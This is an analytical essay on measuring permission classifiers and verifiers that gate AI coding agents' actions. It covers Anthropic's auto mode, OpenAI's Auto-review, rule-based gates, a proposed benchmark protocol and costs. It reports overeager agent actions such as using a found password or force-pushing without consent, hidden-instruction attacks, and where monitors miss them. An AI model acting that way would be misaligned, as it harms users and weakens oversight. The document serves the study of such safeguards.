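The classifier's prompt contains a policy in ordinary English, with more than twenty rules about what to block, a short list of exceptions, and a description of which servers and repositories the user trusts. The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls from the session. When Anthropic added the agent's prose and tool results, the classifier became worse at catching actions that went too far. Removing the user's messages gave the lowest miss rate, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly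 asked for.

If the agent tries to delete "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't tell from its input whether the agent looked it up or invented it. By August, Anthropic had added a few recorded facts to the input, such as whether a repository is public and whether it holds uncommitted work that a command might discard.

### The March 2026 error rates

Anthropic measured the classifier on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees' agents. The second was 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorized, for example by using a password it found. The third was 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data elsewhere.

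| | Real calls (10,000): false alarms | Overeager actions (52): misses | Synthetic data leaks (1,000): misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| After stage one | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| After both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Stage two checks only the actions that stage one flagged, and it can release them but not block others. It can therefore remove false alarms but also add misses. On the real calls, it released roughly 95% of the false alarms, reducing them from about 850 to about 40. It also released about 11% of the overeager actions that stage one had caught.

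Stage one alone would wrongly block about one in 12 harmless calls, compared with about one in 250 when both stages are used. After a wrong block, the agent usually needs to retry once. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns the decision to the user.

The 17% miss rate is very uncertain. If the classifier missed 9 of the 52 actions, the 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 30%. The 6.6% miss rate cannot come from a single verdict on each action, since three misses would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. Both figures may be averages over several runs, but rerunning the classifier on the same 52 actions adds little evidence about how it would treat new ones.

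Each of the 52 overeager actions is in the set because an employee refused it or someone flagged it afterward, so the set leaves out those that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used the set to tune stage one and to compare the different inputs, so the published miss rates are probably somewhat too low.

The false alarm rate is based on a much larger sample. If the classifier wrongly blocked 40 of the 10,000 calls, the interval is only about 0.3% to 0.5%. But that calculation assumes the labels are correct, and Anthropic does not explain how it decided that a call was benign. If it counted every call in the sample as benign, some of the 40 blocks may have been correct, and the true rate would be lower. The true rate could instead be higher if reviewers read the classifier's reasons before judging each block, because they may have excused some wrong ones.

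Anthropic also does not specify whether the 10,000 calls include the file reads and project edits that the fixed rules approve. If the rules approved half of the calls, for example, the classifier's false alarm rate on the rest would be 0.8%.

### When a remark looks like consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. In one example, a user says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent force-pushes, which overwrites the branch's history. The user never mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as approval for the new one.

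The airline's confirmation clause raises the same problem of deciding which actions a "yes" authorizes. Anthropic tried to fix this problem by rewording the classifier's prompt, but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

An independent test suggests this weakness can be severe. For *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), Ji, Li and colleagues wrote 128 server-maintenance requests in which the user's aim was clear but the target, scope or risk level was not. The agent responded with 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went too far (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

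The fixed rules account for part of this, because 93 of the 253 actions were edits inside the project, which the classifier never checks. On the other 160 actions, it missed 70.3% of the violations and raised false alarms on 31.9% of the permissible actions. It blocked violations (about 30%) no more often than permissible actions, so its verdicts on these requests did not distinguish between the two.

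Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and Anthropic's 17% miss rate to the different workload, which seems right. They deliberately made every request ambiguous, and most real requests are presumably clearer. They also submitted the paper less than two weeks after auto mode's release, so later versions may do better. Still, a team whose members habitually give vague instructions will probably have a miss rate above 17%.

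### Paid testers and the classifier

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared the classifier with people. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The classifier judged the same commands.

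Anthropic's published totals are enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

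A gap this large is hard to dismiss, but the study measures only recall, so a verifier that blocked every prompt would have scored 100%. Anthropic reports no false alarm rate from the study for either side of the comparison. It also doesn't report how many different dangerous commands the vendor used. If there were only a few dozen, the classifier's failure to recognize one or two of them could account for many of its 116 misses.

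The testers may also be a poor guide to how developers treat their own work. They had no files of their own to lose, which could have made them careless, but knowing about the evaluation could have made them more careful. A real user also knows what she meant by her request, while the classifier must infer it. That knowledge helps little in judging a clearly dangerous command but a lot in judging an overeager one. Some of the 52 overeager actions are in Anthropic's March test because a person refused them.

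The study also doesn't compare the classifier with fixed rules. A list of forbidden commands might have caught many of the "clearly dangerous" ones too.

Anthropic's other evidence on real use comes from sessions in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Differences in flagging could also affect the comparison. If the safety systems flag harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, auto mode's percentage falls without any reduction in harm.

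Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. After Anthropic changed the classifier in response, the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never seen some of the attacks. Among those, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of the attacks the old version had caught. Anthropic doesn't give corresponding false alarm rates, so part of the improvement could come from blocking more actions overall.

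Customers' figures are harder still to interpret. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's product site, reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier does useful work without holding up legitimate tasks. But at a false alarm rate of 0.4% per call, a harmless session of 26 calls already has a 10% chance of at least one wrong block:

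*1 − 0.996²⁶ ≈ 0.10*

Gusto's figure would therefore fit a classifier whose blocks were nearly all correct, and also one whose blocks were nearly all wrong.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and blocks network access. It has to ask for approval to do anything outside the sandbox. Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, sends those requests to a second Codex agent instead of a person. According to the product's documentation, *Auto-review*, this reviewer reads a shortened record of the session that includes tool results, which Claude Code's classifier does not receive. The reviewer can also look up missing facts with read-only commands, but it rarely does.

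*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the use of auto-review inside OpenAI with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and had no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of 3, which is in line with OpenAI's claim that sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often with auto-review.

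These numbers measure how often Auto-review interrupts people, but not how often it is wrong, because nobody has labeled the 720 actions. The same 99% approval rate could come with very different error rates. Suppose that 10 of the actions were dangerous. If all seven denials were among those 10, the reviewer missed 30% of the dangerous actions and raised no false alarms. If all seven were of harmless actions, it missed every dangerous action and had a false alarm rate of 1%.

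OpenAI also ran the reviewer on requests that employees had already approved by hand in March 2026, and it approved 99.1% of them. If the employees were always right, the 0.9% it denied were false alarms. But Anthropic's testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands, so a person's approval is weak evidence that an action was safe. Some of the reviewer's denials may therefore have been correct.

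The error rate also depends on which actions are counted. Including actions that stayed inside the sandbox raises OpenAI's approval rate to 99.93% and lowers the share not approved from 0.9% to 0.07%. Anthropic's 0.4% lies between those two figures, but readers can't tell which product raises fewer false alarms without knowing which calls Anthropic's figure covers.

Trębacz and colleagues report three labeled tests, all of which measure recall. The reviewer, running on GPT-5.4 with little reasoning, denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic actions that followed an attacker's hidden instructions to run code, steal secrets or upload data. It caught 96.1% of cases on the hard version of MonitoringBench.

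The second figure falls to 90.2% if the test also includes destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer mostly allowed these actions because they were not serious enough to reject, and that researchers often agreed. The third figure counts a whole run as caught if the reviewer would reject any action in it, so a reviewer that rejects actions freely is more likely to catch each run. OpenAI does not report the sizes of these tests or the false alarm rates for harmless actions of the same kinds.

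Newer figures for both products come from Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026. It tried 72 hidden-instruction attacks ten times each on agents using a web browser. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.0% of attempts when Codex had full access to the computer and in 5.8% with Auto-review. The sandbox may account for some of that drop, since full access removes it.

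No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks, so the classifier had almost nothing to prevent. The attackers had also prepared their attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon after the test.

### What fixed rules would have done alone

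Both products combine fixed controls with a model, and the fixed controls settle many actions before any model reviews them. In OpenAI's illustration, the sandbox alone handles 93% of actions. Customers add more rules. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, forbid recursive deletes outright, and the classifier judges only the remaining actions.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports how fixed rules without a language model would have performed on the same actions. In OpenAI's data, a sandbox that refused everything outside its limits would have blocked all 720 requests, including the 713 that the reviewer approved. That rule is very crude, though, and a developer replacing the reviewer would write better ones.

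Researchers outside both companies have come closest to making the missing comparison. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode alongside CARE, a checker that applies fixed rules to the text of a command and passes unclear cases to an LLM judge. GLM-5.3-Flash was the agent throughout. At least 95% of CARE's decisions took about a hundredth of a second or less, which is too fast for a call to a language model, so the rules must have made nearly all of them.

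The evaluation used two benchmarks. SABER has 682 programming tasks in which the obvious way to carry out a request does some harm. YoloFS-Ext has 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a particular tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each YoloFS-Ext task has a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| Verifier | SABER: tasks ending in harm | YoloFS-Ext: tasks ending in harm | Harmful commands blocked | Safe twins blocked |
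|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – | – |
| CARE | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Caper, inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 62.7% | 2.0% |

CARE and auto mode did about equally well on SABER, with nearly identical confidence intervals of roughly 12% to 18%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using rules rather than a model, because auto mode ran inside Claude Code and CARE ran in a different harness. Auto mode also used GPT-5.6 Luna instead of its usual classifier model, and each task ran only once.

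On YoloFS-Ext, both verifiers blocked harmful commands exactly as often as harmless ones. The command `make clean`, for example, may delete temporary files in one project and source code in another, depending on a file not named in the command. A verifier that reads only the conversation and the command can't tell the two cases apart, whether it uses rules or a language model.

Wu and colleagues built Caper to supply the missing information. It runs each command in a container, records which files changed and what the command tried to send, and gives that record to an LLM judge. If the judge blocks the command, Caper restores the container to its earlier state. Replacing auto mode's classifier with Caper in Claude Code cut harmful outcomes on YoloFS-Ext from 62.7% to 6.9%, with the same agent and judge model. However, Wu and colleagues also built YoloFS-Ext, around the kind of harm that Caper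 can observe, and the improvement on SABER was much smaller. Caper can't undo an email or a change to a remote database, so its container has no network access. It therefore can't try many of the actions that Auto-review has to judge.

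## Designing a fair benchmark

Each existing study compares only some kinds of verifier, often on tasks and labels chosen by the developer of one of them. A fairer comparison could use existing methods, but it would need far more test cases and would have to avoid several errors that have distorted published results.

### Choosing the tasks

Reddy and colleagues list five conditions that a benchmark must meet to measure the benefit of gates like theirs, and each condition prevents a different error.

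| Condition | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Structured calls: every action names a tool and its arguments in a fixed format | Mistakes in reading the agent's text count as mistakes by the verifier |
| Permissive tools: a tool carries out a forbidden call without an error | The tool stops the violation itself, so even a perfect verifier looks useless |
| State-decidable policy: code can test each rule from the call and the database | The test penalizes a gate for clauses it could never check |
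| Final-state scoring: the benchmark inspects the database at the end | An agent passes because it reports success, even after a forbidden change |
| Tasks that provoke violations | Agents hardly ever break a rule, so there are no misses to count |

The airline tasks in τ²-bench meet all five conditions, but the retail tasks fall short because their tools already reject many forbidden calls. WorkBench, a set of simulated office tasks, comes close, but its tasks rarely give the agent a reason to break a rule. When Reddy and colleagues tried five gates on it, only one blocked anything, and in that case the agent had forgotten a step. They found no other independent benchmark that met all five conditions.

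Requiring a state-decidable policy makes sense in a study of gates, but it unfairly favors code in a comparison with language models. If code can settle every clause in the test, correct code gets a perfect score and a language model can at best tie. A test set of mostly unclear cases favors language models instead. For instance, the rules in *AgentTrust* did well on its first 300 scenarios but fell far behind LLM judges on a later set where the harm depended mainly on intent.

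The share of violations that need judgment can determine which checker scores better on a benchmark. Suppose that a gate misses 2% of the violations of decidable clauses and 60% of those that need judgment, while an LLM judge misses 10% of both. The gate has the lower overall miss rate if fewer than 14% of the violations need judgment, and the judge does if more do. A fair test should include both types of clause and report the results for each separately.

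*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) makes a similar criticism of research on language models that grade agents' tool use. Earlier studies usually gave one overall figure for a model's reliability, based on a small sample. *AgentJudgeBench* instead divides 321,648 evaluations by difficulty and other conditions.

People should decide which clauses need judgment, since Rhodes found that models often disagree about this. A partly decidable clause, such as the airline's insurance rule, should count as a judgment clause because no verifier can settle it from the records alone.

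The benchmark should check the sequence of executed calls as well as the final state. An agent that cancels a trip before asking the customer for permission leaves the database in the same state as one that asks first.

Grading by final state can also pass an agent that did nothing. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* describes a customer who asks to return two orders. The agent transfers her to a human without returning either, and the benchmark passes it because the database hasn't changed. Errors like this favor a verifier that blocks too much, so a fair benchmark needs to report results separately for tasks that call for a change and tasks that call for a refusal.

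### Labels and ambiguous clauses

Labels should not come from any verifier being tested or from the material used to build it. In Althoubi's shell-command test, for example, the labels for options came from the same manuals as the checker's lists.

*NOMOS* shows why it isn't enough to have someone write a separate set of rules. It audited a sample of calls and found that its hand-written reference rules lacked the same two retail clauses as the compiled gate, on refunds and same-item exchanges. Adding both clauses to the reference rules raised the measured violation rate from 27.7% to 30.8% without the gate and from 3.3% to 6.9% with it. The original reference rules had therefore missed about half of the violations that the gate let through.

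Some clauses have no single correct label. The airline's confirmation clause, for example, has a strict reading, in which each change needs its own "yes", and a lenient one, in which a single "yes" covers everything the agent announced. *NOMOS* reports the share of changes that broke the policy under each reading:

| | Each change needs its own "yes" | One "yes" covers a batch |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, no gate | 66.3% | 36.8% |
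| Airline, gate | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Retail, no gate | 30.8% | 13.6% |
| Retail, gate | 6.9% | 5.3% |

The gate reduces violations under both readings, but a verifier's error rates would depend heavily on which reading is used to label the changes. Without the gate, the airline agent made 353 changes. Of these, 234 were violations on the strict reading and about 130 on the lenient one, so 104 changes are labeled differently under the two readings. A verifier that enforced the lenient reading perfectly would miss 44% of the violations under the strict labels (104 of 234). One that enforced the strict reading perfectly would falsely flag 47% of the allowed changes under the lenient labels (104 of 223).

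The simplest remedy for an ambiguous policy clause is to rewrite it so that every verifier receives the same clear rule. This works for the main comparison, but real policies are often ambiguous, so the test should also keep some clauses in their original wording. For those, two people should label each action from the policy and the full record, without seeing any verifier's verdict, and a third should settle disagreements. If both labels are defensible, the benchmark should keep both and report results under each. Removing the disputed actions, as *AgentTrust* did, makes the test easier than checking actions against real policies.

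Careful labeling is slow. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, three experts spent a combined 89 hours reviewing the 496 runs, or about 10.8 minutes per run.

### Checking generated cases with a solver

Because people label slowly, it is tempting to let a language model write the test cases. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MANTRA*, have a model describe the same rules twice and use a solver to find where the two descriptions disagree. One of their examples is a company's manual for buying hardware. The method has five steps:

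1. Software picks a few related passages from the manual, and a language model writes a scenario based on them. For example, an employee wants a monitor that the company already has in stock.
2. The model writes compliance checks for that scenario, such as "the agent must look up the inventory" and "the agent must not create a purchase order".
3. In a separate step, the model writes a world model of the same passages. For each tool, this states what must be true before a call and what the call changes.
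4. Software translates the checks and the world model into logic, and the solver Z3 searches for sequences of up to 16 calls on which they disagree.
5. When Z3 finds one, a language model decides which description is wrong and proposes a correction. The process repeats for up to five rounds.

Z3 runs two kinds of search. The forward search looks for a sequence that passes every check but makes a call whose precondition is false:

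*all checks ∧ effects of the calls ∧ NOT (preconditions)*

Such a sequence suggests that a check is missing or that the world model is too strict. For instance, the checks may require the agent to assign a warehouse worker to fetch the monitor but not forbid a purchase order for the same item.

The backward search takes one check at a time and looks for a sequence that the world model allows and that fails only this check:

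*world model ∧ all other checks ∧ NOT (this check)*

A result here suggests the check is too strict. For example, it may always require a step that the manual requires only when an item is out of stock.

Anand and colleagues generated 703 cases from six manuals. The automatic process accepted 297, and the researchers removed 12 of these after inspection, leaving 285. Once a case is finished, code can score an agent's calls without a language model.

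Z3 can show that the two descriptions agree, but not that they match the manual. GPT-5.4 wrote both, so it could make the same mistake in each, and Z3 would find no conflict. Anand and colleagues found no such shared mistake when they inspected the accepted cases. That is encouraging, but reviewers can also share a misreading, as the basic-economy rule in *NOMOS* shows. The language model that resolves conflicts could also change the correct description to match the wrong one. The check would miss any conflict that takes 17 or more calls to appear.

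The process may also favor rule-based checkers. It dropped about 60% of the generated cases, and vague clauses seem more likely than clear ones to produce two conflicting descriptions. The checks cover only the tool calls, so they can't determine whether a customer agreed to something.

Many of the checks don't suit action verifiers either. When Anand and colleagues tested six models as agents, 76% of the 10,895 failed checks involved a required call that was missing from the record. An action verifier can't catch the omission itself, but it can catch a later action that depended on the missing call. The useful checks are therefore those that forbid a call or require something to happen before it. A method like this could supply many of the test cases for decidable clauses, but people would still have to write and label the cases that require judgment.

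### Equal information and preparation

A verifier can win a comparison just because it had better information. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) gives the same context to all seven models that judge tool calls. Equal context is harder to arrange when one verifier is code that reads a database and another is a language model that reads a transcript, especially because agent software often shortens transcripts. According to the paper, OpenAI's toolkit for building agents includes a function that cuts tool outputs longer than 500 characters unless they come from the last two turns. If that function removed part of a booking record, the language model might miss a violation that the code could find in the database. The benchmark would then measure the effect of shortening the transcript.

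The harness should give every verifier the policy text, the proposed action, the full history and read-only access to the database. A verifier's developer may choose not to use all of these. For example, Claude Code's classifier ignores tool results by design. Any violations a verifier misses as a result should count against it.

Each team should also have the same preparation time and the same labeled examples, whether it writes rules, specifications or prompts. *AgentTrust*'s first comparison didn't meet this standard, because its developer used the test scenarios to prepare the rules but not the LLM judge. Hours are an inexact measure, since a specialist in formal methods may cost more than someone who edits prompts, but reporting them at least shows how much time each team spent.

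A fair benchmark needs test policies that the teams haven't already built their systems around, as well as secret test actions. Reddy and colleagues wrote and tested their gates on the same 50 tasks, and they acknowledge that new tasks would be a cleaner test. Rule writers have to see a policy before they can write rules for it, so the test needs two phases. The teams first develop their compilers, rule languages and prompts on practice policies. The organizers then release the test policies, and each team has a fixed number of hours to adapt its system without seeing the test actions.

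Even a careful comparison by one system's developers can fall short of a fair benchmark. *NOMOS* re-ran Progent, a rival system in which a language model writes a set of permissions for each user request, using the same agent model, banking tasks, attacks and scoring as for its own gate. Attacks succeeded in 5.6% of runs with Progent and in none with the gate. The agent completed 62.5% of legitimate tasks with Progent and 70.8% with the gate, but with only 16 tasks, that difference could be due to chance. The researchers could reproduce only Progent's automatic version, not the one with hand-written permissions. They had also revised their own banking policy after looking at runs without attacks, so the gate's result on legitimate tasks did not come from an unseen test.

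A fair benchmark should use current models, because an old one can make a whole kind of verifier look weak. GPT-4o misjudged about a fifth of Ramani and colleagues' plans, while GPT-5 made almost no mistakes.

A test of self-verification should use actions that the agent's own model proposed, because Khullar and colleagues found that models judge their own actions more leniently. The harness can save the full conversation and database each time an agent running without a verifier proposes an action. Every verifier then judges the same saved actions. The self-verification check continues from the saved conversation, where the action still appears as the model's own.

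Real mistakes are harder to collect than artificial ones. *Judges Follow the Reference* has one dataset of 644 wrong calls from the runs of 30 models and another of 2,334 wrong calls, each made by changing one argument of a correct call according to a rule. The labels on the altered calls are fairly certain, but code may detect mechanical changes more easily than real mistakes. Altered calls also can't test self-verification, because no model made them. Artificial violations are still useful for rare kinds of harm if the benchmark reports them separately.

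### Scoring the verdicts

The organizers should decide before the test what happens when a checker abstains, times out or crashes. They should report how often each occurs and give both error rates twice, once counting these cases as "allow" and once as "block". Five of Yang's conclusions about combinations of verifiers reversed when he changed how he counted requests for human review.

If one verifier has fewer misses but more false alarms, neither is clearly better. An LLM judge that gives each action a risk score can block at any threshold, and plotting the two error rates at each threshold gives a curve. A gate usually gives a single point, so it is natural to compare it with the judge at the threshold where both have the same false alarm rate. The organizers should choose that threshold using the practice data, because choosing it on the test data would favor the judge.

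*AgentTrust* includes a comparison of this kind. In its first version, adding a judge to the rules reduced misses but raised false alarms, so it was unclear whether the judge had helped. The second version counts the judge's flag only when its confidence passes a threshold. On the 630 scenarios, the false alarm rate is 2.1% with or without the judge, but the rules alone miss 6.1% of dangerous actions, compared with 0.9% when the judge is added. This is much clearer evidence that the judge helps, although the right threshold varied between model providers.

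Precision needs adjusting to a realistic base rate of violations, and the false alarm rate may need adjusting too. A good test includes many near misses, which are permissible actions that closely resemble violations, but an agent in real use presumably proposes far fewer of them. Suppose a verifier blocks 5% of near misses and 0.2% of ordinary actions. In a test with 3,000 near misses and 6,500 ordinary actions, its false alarm rate is 1.7%. If near misses make up only 2% of the permissible actions in real use, the rate falls to 0.3%. With 95% recall, and with violations making up 1% of all actions, the verifier's precision would be 76% at the 0.3% false alarm rate but only 36% at the 1.7% rate.

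Gains in task success depend on the mix of tasks in a similar way. In Reddy and colleagues' main test, success rose by 19.2 percentage points on the 26 tasks where a gate blocked something and by 5.0 points on the other 24:

*(26/50 × 19.2) + (24/50 × 5.0) ≈ 12.4 points*

If gates blocked something in only a tenth of tasks and had no effect on the rest, the same 19.2-point gain in those tasks would raise the overall average by about 2 points. A benchmark should therefore report how often each verifier blocked something as well as the average gain.

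### Errors in the test software

The software that runs and scores a test can also make a verifier look better or worse than it is. For example, when AgentDojo counted calls that the *NOMOS* gate had refused, it reported a 10.5% attack success rate for Llama 3.3 on the Slack tasks, even though none of the malicious calls ran. The attack takes three calls: invite a new user, add them to a channel and then remove them. Gemma 4 never issued all three, so testing only that model would not have revealed the error.

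Replaying a run can create a similar problem. τ²-bench computes the final score by repeating the agent's recorded calls in a fresh copy of the environment, which has no verifier. If the record includes a cancellation that the gate refused, the replay may carry it out, and the agent then fails because of a cancellation that never happened in the original run. Reddy and colleagues avoid this by deleting refused calls from the record before scoring.

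Crashes can also bias the results. In two of the workspace runs reported in *NOMOS*, the agent kept trying after each refusal until the conversation no longer fit in the model's context. AgentDojo counted both runs as successful attacks, although the gate had refused all 82 attempted changes. A verifier that blocks more often will probably cause more of these crashes, so this scoring error would affect it more.

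An action verifier also cannot stop some attacks. In one AgentDojo attack, the attacker only wants the agent to recommend a hotel in its reply, so there is no action to block. Four of the gate's five failures in the travel tests were of this kind.

Reference answers need checking as well. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* describes a customer who cancels two trips and asks what her other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly answers $708, but the benchmark fails it because the reply doesn't contain "1628", a total that includes the canceled trips.

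Scoring with a language model would not remove such errors, and it adds random variation. The same study ran LiveMCPBench, a benchmark with an LLM grader, 23 times with the same agent model. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, partly because the agent behaved differently each time and partly because the grader wrote new criteria for each run. The study's own benchmark uses code to check the database and files, and uses a language model only to judge things like the quality of a reply. The model can't overrule a failed check. This method agreed with experts on 95.5% of runs, though on different tasks from those in the audit.

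Organizers can find many of these problems by first testing two dummy verifiers, one that allows everything and one that blocks every change. The first should give the same results as having no verifier, apart from random variation. With the second, the database should never change, and no attack that requires a change should succeed. If either happens, the error is in the test software.

### A worked protocol

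A protocol that meets these requirements could have two stages. In the first, every verifier judges the same saved actions. In the second, each verifier is attached to a running agent. The conditions would be:

| Condition | How it checks an action |
|---|---|
| No verifier | It doesn't |
| Self-verification | The agent's own model judges the action in the same conversation |
| LLM judge | A current model from another developer judges it in a separate call |
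| Rules | A gate tests it, using rules written within the preparation budget |
| Formal checker | A solver tests it against a specification written within the same budget |
| Hybrid | The same rules and the same LLM judge run in sequence |

The first stage could also repeat self-verification in a fresh context, to separate the effect of the conversation from that of using the same model. The second stage should include an agent with no verifier but with the rules restated in its prompt, a comparison missing from Reddy and colleagues' study. Every verifier in the second stage should send the same kind of refusal message, one that names only the clause.

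The number of saved actions depends on how precisely the test should measure each error rate. For an expected rate *p* and a margin of error *d*, the usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval gives the number of independent actions as:

*n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²*

For a miss rate of 5%, measured to within 1.1 percentage points either way, this is:

*3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.011² ≈ 1,500 violations*

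The test needs 1,500 violations of decidable clauses and another 1,500 of clauses that need judgment, because it reports a separate miss rate for each group. With only 100 of each, a 5% miss rate would have a margin of error of about 4.3 points, making it hard to distinguish from 9%. Even if a formal checker missed none of the 1,500, its true miss rate could be as high as 0.2%.

Measuring a false alarm rate takes more actions, because small differences in the rate matter more when violations are rare. Measuring a rate of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 permissible actions. If recall is 95% and 1% of actions are violations, that margin puts precision between 44% and 55%. With only 1,500 permissible actions, the range would be 39% to 66%.

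These 12,500 actions could come from ten test policies. Each policy would supply 150 violations of decidable clauses, 150 violations that need judgment, 300 near misses and 650 ordinary permissible actions. Results should also be reported separately for each policy, since a verifier could do well on average but fail badly on one.

The formula assumes that the actions are independent, which is hard to achieve. An agent that misunderstands a request may propose the same forbidden change three times, and a verifier that misses it once will probably miss it again. If each scenario contributes *m* violations and the verdicts on them have correlation *ρ*, the required number of violations is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With three violations per scenario and a correlation of 0.5, the test would need 3,000 violations of each type instead of 1,500.

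A large number of test actions can be misleading if many of them are repeats. *AgentTrust* reports that its system never fully blocked a harmless action in a simulation with 45,000 actions. But the simulation replayed 30 streams, and the paper's three test sets contain only 1,119 different actions, so most of the 45,000 were presumably repeats.

With one violation per scenario, the benchmark would need 3,000 scenarios for the violations alone, while τ²-bench has 278 tasks. Generated cases could supply many of these scenarios where the clauses are decidable. Labeling is the larger task. At 10.8 minutes each, labeling 12,500 actions would take 2,250 hours, more than one person's working year. That rate comes from judging complete runs, so a single action may take less time.

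Testing every verifier on the same actions makes differences between them easier to detect. Suppose one verifier misses 5% of violations, another misses 3%, and both miss the same 2%. The margin of error on the 2-point difference is about 1.0 point if both are tested on the same 1,500 violations, and 1.4 points if each is tested on a separate set of 1,500.

For the second stage, published results give a rough idea of how many tasks are necessary. *NOMOS* compared its gate with an LLM verifier on 50 airline tasks, and the confidence interval for the difference in pass^5 extended 12 points either way. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so reducing it to 5 points would take:

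*50 × (12/5)² ≈ 290 tasks*

Running each task more often is a poor substitute for adding tasks. When Reddy and colleagues increased the number of runs per task from 5 to 15, the confidence interval for the gain barely changed, from 4.0–21.2 points to 4.1–21.3. Most of the uncertainty came from differences between the 50 tasks, and more runs of the same tasks can't reduce it.

A reasonable second stage would have 300 tasks, half calling for a change and half for a refusal. Running each task five times under each of seven conditions, including the one with restated rules, would take 10,500 runs. Airline runs in *NOMOS* took 20 to 37 seconds on average. At those speeds, the whole stage would take at most about 110 hours, even if the tasks were run one at a time.

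## Comparing costs and choosing a threshold

When one verifier has fewer misses and another has fewer false alarms, the better choice depends on what each error costs. Verifiers also cost money to build and run. Adding up these costs in dollars gives one figure per verifier, although some inputs are hard to estimate.

### The costs to count

For a verifier that checks N actions, the expected cost per action is:

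*F/N + c + (1 − p)·a·A + p·m·M*

F is the cost of preparing the verifier and keeping it up to date over N actions, and c is the cost of one check. The base rate of violations is p, the false alarm rate is a, and the miss rate is m. A is the average cost of a false alarm, and M is the average cost of a miss. Without a verifier, every violation gets through, so the average cost per action is *p·M*.

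c should include the cost of delay if a person is waiting. At $60 an hour, one second of someone's time costs about 1.7 cents, often more than the model call that caused the wait. For an agent running overnight, the same second costs almost nothing. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measured the delay that verifiers added to each task of a simulated robot. AgentSpec's rules added almost none, guards that make one model call per check added 0.12 to 0.60 seconds, and designs with several calls added 7.6 to 22.8 seconds. The study classes two of the slow designs as rule-based, although they use a language model to interpret the scene or the action.

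A false alarm may only force a retry, or it may make the whole task fail. If the harness sends blocked actions to a person, A also includes that person's time. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, treats this time as a separate cost because waiting times rise steeply as the review queue fills.

M is the hardest input to estimate, since most misses may do little harm and a few may be disastrous. If one miss in 1,000 causes $50,000 of damage and the rest cause none, the average, M, is $50. A company that could not survive a $50,000 loss should not rely on that average.

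### Published preparation costs

Most published figures for preparation costs cover only model calls. *NOMOS* compiled its airline rules with 40 calls to a self-hosted model, which it counts as $0, or with 40 calls to a frontier model for $1.02. For the hand-written rules, it lists only "engineer time", with no hours or price. It also gives no price for the hand-written list of conditions that the compiler depends on.

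*ActPlane* (2026), which presents a system that enforces rules inside the operating system, reports that an agent running GPT-5.5 translated 607 written policies from software projects into rules for $0.028 each. The paper estimates that an engineer would cost about $11 per rule. That roughly fits *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), which reports that experienced annotators need 5 to 8 minutes per rule, not counting the time spent settling disagreements.

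Inexpensive rules may need revision. In a test with 114 violations, ActPlane failed to correct 28. A model revised the rules once, using evidence from each failure, and the new rules corrected 26 of the 28. But the researchers describe rerunning only those 28 cases, which can't show whether the revised rules block more permitted actions than the original rules did.

Formal specifications have traditionally taken far more work to write. According to *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026), writing a precise one takes expert knowledge and often more effort than verifying the program itself. *SpecAgent* (2026) cites a project in which people spent five months specifying and verifying one parser.

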